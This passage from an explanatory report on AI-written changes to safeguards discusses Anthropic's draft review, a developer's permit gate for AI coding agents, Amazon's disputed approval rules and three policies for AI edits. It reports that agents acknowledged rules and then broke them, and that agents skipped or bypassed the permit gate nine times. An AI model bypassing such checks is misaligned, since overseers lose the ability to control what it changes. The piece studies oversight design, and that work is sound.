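Outsiders also can't tell what the review missed. Claude compared the draft with Anthropic's records, so it could easily have overlooked a problem that nobody had recorded. A similar review in February would have found no log of the unfiltered contractor traffic, though it might have noticed the flag in the code that caused the problem. Anthropic could measure how much such a review misses by deleting a few known incidents from a draft and counting how many of them Claude reports as missing.

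An outside reviewer has more control over what becomes public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and published both its original review and an updated one. It also promised another review if Anthropic's public version changed in a way that affected METR's opinions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't.

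### A gate that checked the paperwork

The developer Christopher Meiklejohn uses Claude to build Zabriskie, an app where music fans discuss what they are hearing. He found that AI agents would read a rule, acknowledge it and then break it, so he built a gate that blocked any pull request without a permit. The permit was a file stating how risky the change was, which parts of the code it could touch and which tests supported it. Riskier changes also needed a proof file with recent test results.

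*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes nine times when agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit. Several of Meiklejohn's fixes only made the written instructions more emphatic. One added a script that stopped an agent from submitting code without a permit, but it worked only where someone had installed it. A later version blocked every submission because it changed a file and then rejected the submission for containing a changed file.

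Claude wrote most of these fixes, and Meiklejohn approved them. He later admitted that in his reviews he, like the agents, had treated a new sentence in a file as a real constraint. So a human reviewer can also share an AI author's blind spot.

In April 2026, an agent added a heart animation that made nearly every page of the app go blank after it loaded. The gate had worked as intended, since the agent had a valid permit and the change passed its tests, but those tests checked the page only while it was loading.

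The gate and the other tests would have delayed a fix by about ten minutes. Meiklejohn didn't want to wait during a live concert, so he bypassed the gate and restored an earlier version directly through his hosting service. Without that emergency route, the gate would have prolonged the outage. He then added a test that fails if a page crashes.

A week later he removed the gate. In *The Tax on the Happy Path* (2026), he explains that the gate had failed four of the last 100 test runs, each time because of a test that also failed outside the gate. Its rules on scope and risk had blocked nothing. Each time the main code changed, every pending pull request that needed a proof file had to be retested to get a new one. In a busy week, a single pull request could be retested five or six times.

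One hundred runs are too few to show that the gate was useless. Even if it had been the only check to catch a bad change in an average of one run in 50, there would have been a 13% chance of no such catch in 100 runs. Having to declare a scope may also have discouraged agents from straying outside it, in which case the gate would have prevented out-of-scope changes without having to block any.

Meiklejohn now asks whether a gate catches failures that other checks would miss, and whether it prevents enough harm to justify the work of passing it. For an ordinary app, a few weeks of data may be enough to answer both questions. A gate that protects against rare but serious harm could be worth keeping even if it catches nothing for years, so a company would have to test it by introducing faults on purpose.

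Meiklejohn had not built a replacement by 21 April. He still thinks agents should declare the scope, risk and evidence for each change, but he didn't know how to check a declaration continuously without repeating the tests. Most of the gate's removal was an ordinary code change, but only an administrator could change the setting that made the gate compulsory. This division is sensible for any safeguard that agents help to maintain.

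### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's retail site, The Decoder relayed an unconfirmed Financial Times report that the company's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false" and said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026).

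Accounts of what caused the outages also differ. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

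Internal documents suggest that Amazon made it harder to change its most important systems. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, a temporary programme added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems, including those for ordering and payments.

Amazon confirms that it now requires peer review for access to live systems, a rule it introduced after an earlier incident. In December 2025, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending briefly failed in one of the company's 39 cloud regions. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause the same problem with any tool or with manual work.

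Amazon's confirmed rule, which requires peer review for access to a live system, is easier to enforce than the reported rule for AI-assisted changes because it applies whether or not someone used AI. The reported rule relies on engineers to disclose their use of AI, and when AI contributes to most changes, it does little to narrow down which ones need review. It is also unclear whether the reported rule would have applied to the wiki incident, because a person acted on the AI's advice.

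### Three rules for AI edits

A company could ban AI edits to safeguards, allow them with a person's approval, or allow them if independent automatic checks pass.

| Rule | What it stops | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI edits to safeguards | An agent directly loosening its own limits | Safeguards in files that nobody listed; bad AI advice that a person follows | Slower fixes |
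| AI edits with human approval | Changes that a careful reader would question | Faults that the reader doesn't understand or look for | Reviewers' time |
| AI edits with independent automatic checks | Faults that the checks test for | Everything else | Building the checks and keeping agents from editing them |

A ban on AI systems writing changes to their own safeguards suits controls that are small and rarely change, such as a spending limit or the list of people who may switch off a log, because a person can edit these in minutes. A ban is much less practical for the code behind a classifier or monitor. At Anthropic, it would exclude the AI system that writes more than 80% of the company's code, and it could delay an urgent fix while attackers are exploiting a weakness.

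The volume of AI-written code is a poor reason to drop human approval of safeguard changes. Suppose a company's 400 developers each open 44 pull requests a month, about the rate in He and colleagues' study, for a total of 17,600. If 1% of them affect a safeguard and each takes 45 minutes to review, the reviews take 132 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Those 176 changes may be harder to identify than to review.

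Approval is worth little if the approver doesn't understand the change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor selects a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without AI help. Those people would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but not why a model's internals produce a given answer, which researchers often can't explain. If they failed, development of that work and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem.

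The proposal lacks direct evidence that such audits make AI development safer, but Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. A company could start by asking whoever approves a safeguard change to explain, without AI help, what the agent can now do that it couldn't do before.

Automatic checks are most useful when the safeguard is an explicit rule. For example, a program can prove that a new permission policy allows nothing the old one didn't, whoever wrote it. Checks are less reliable when they depend on the same understanding of the safeguard as the change does. If one model writes a safeguard, writes its tests and reviews it, the model could misunderstand the safeguard's purpose in the same way each time, and the tests and review would miss the error.

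A company can also use different rules for different edits. For example, it could automatically accept an agent's edit to a permission policy if a formal comparison proves that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't, and otherwise send the edit to a person for review.
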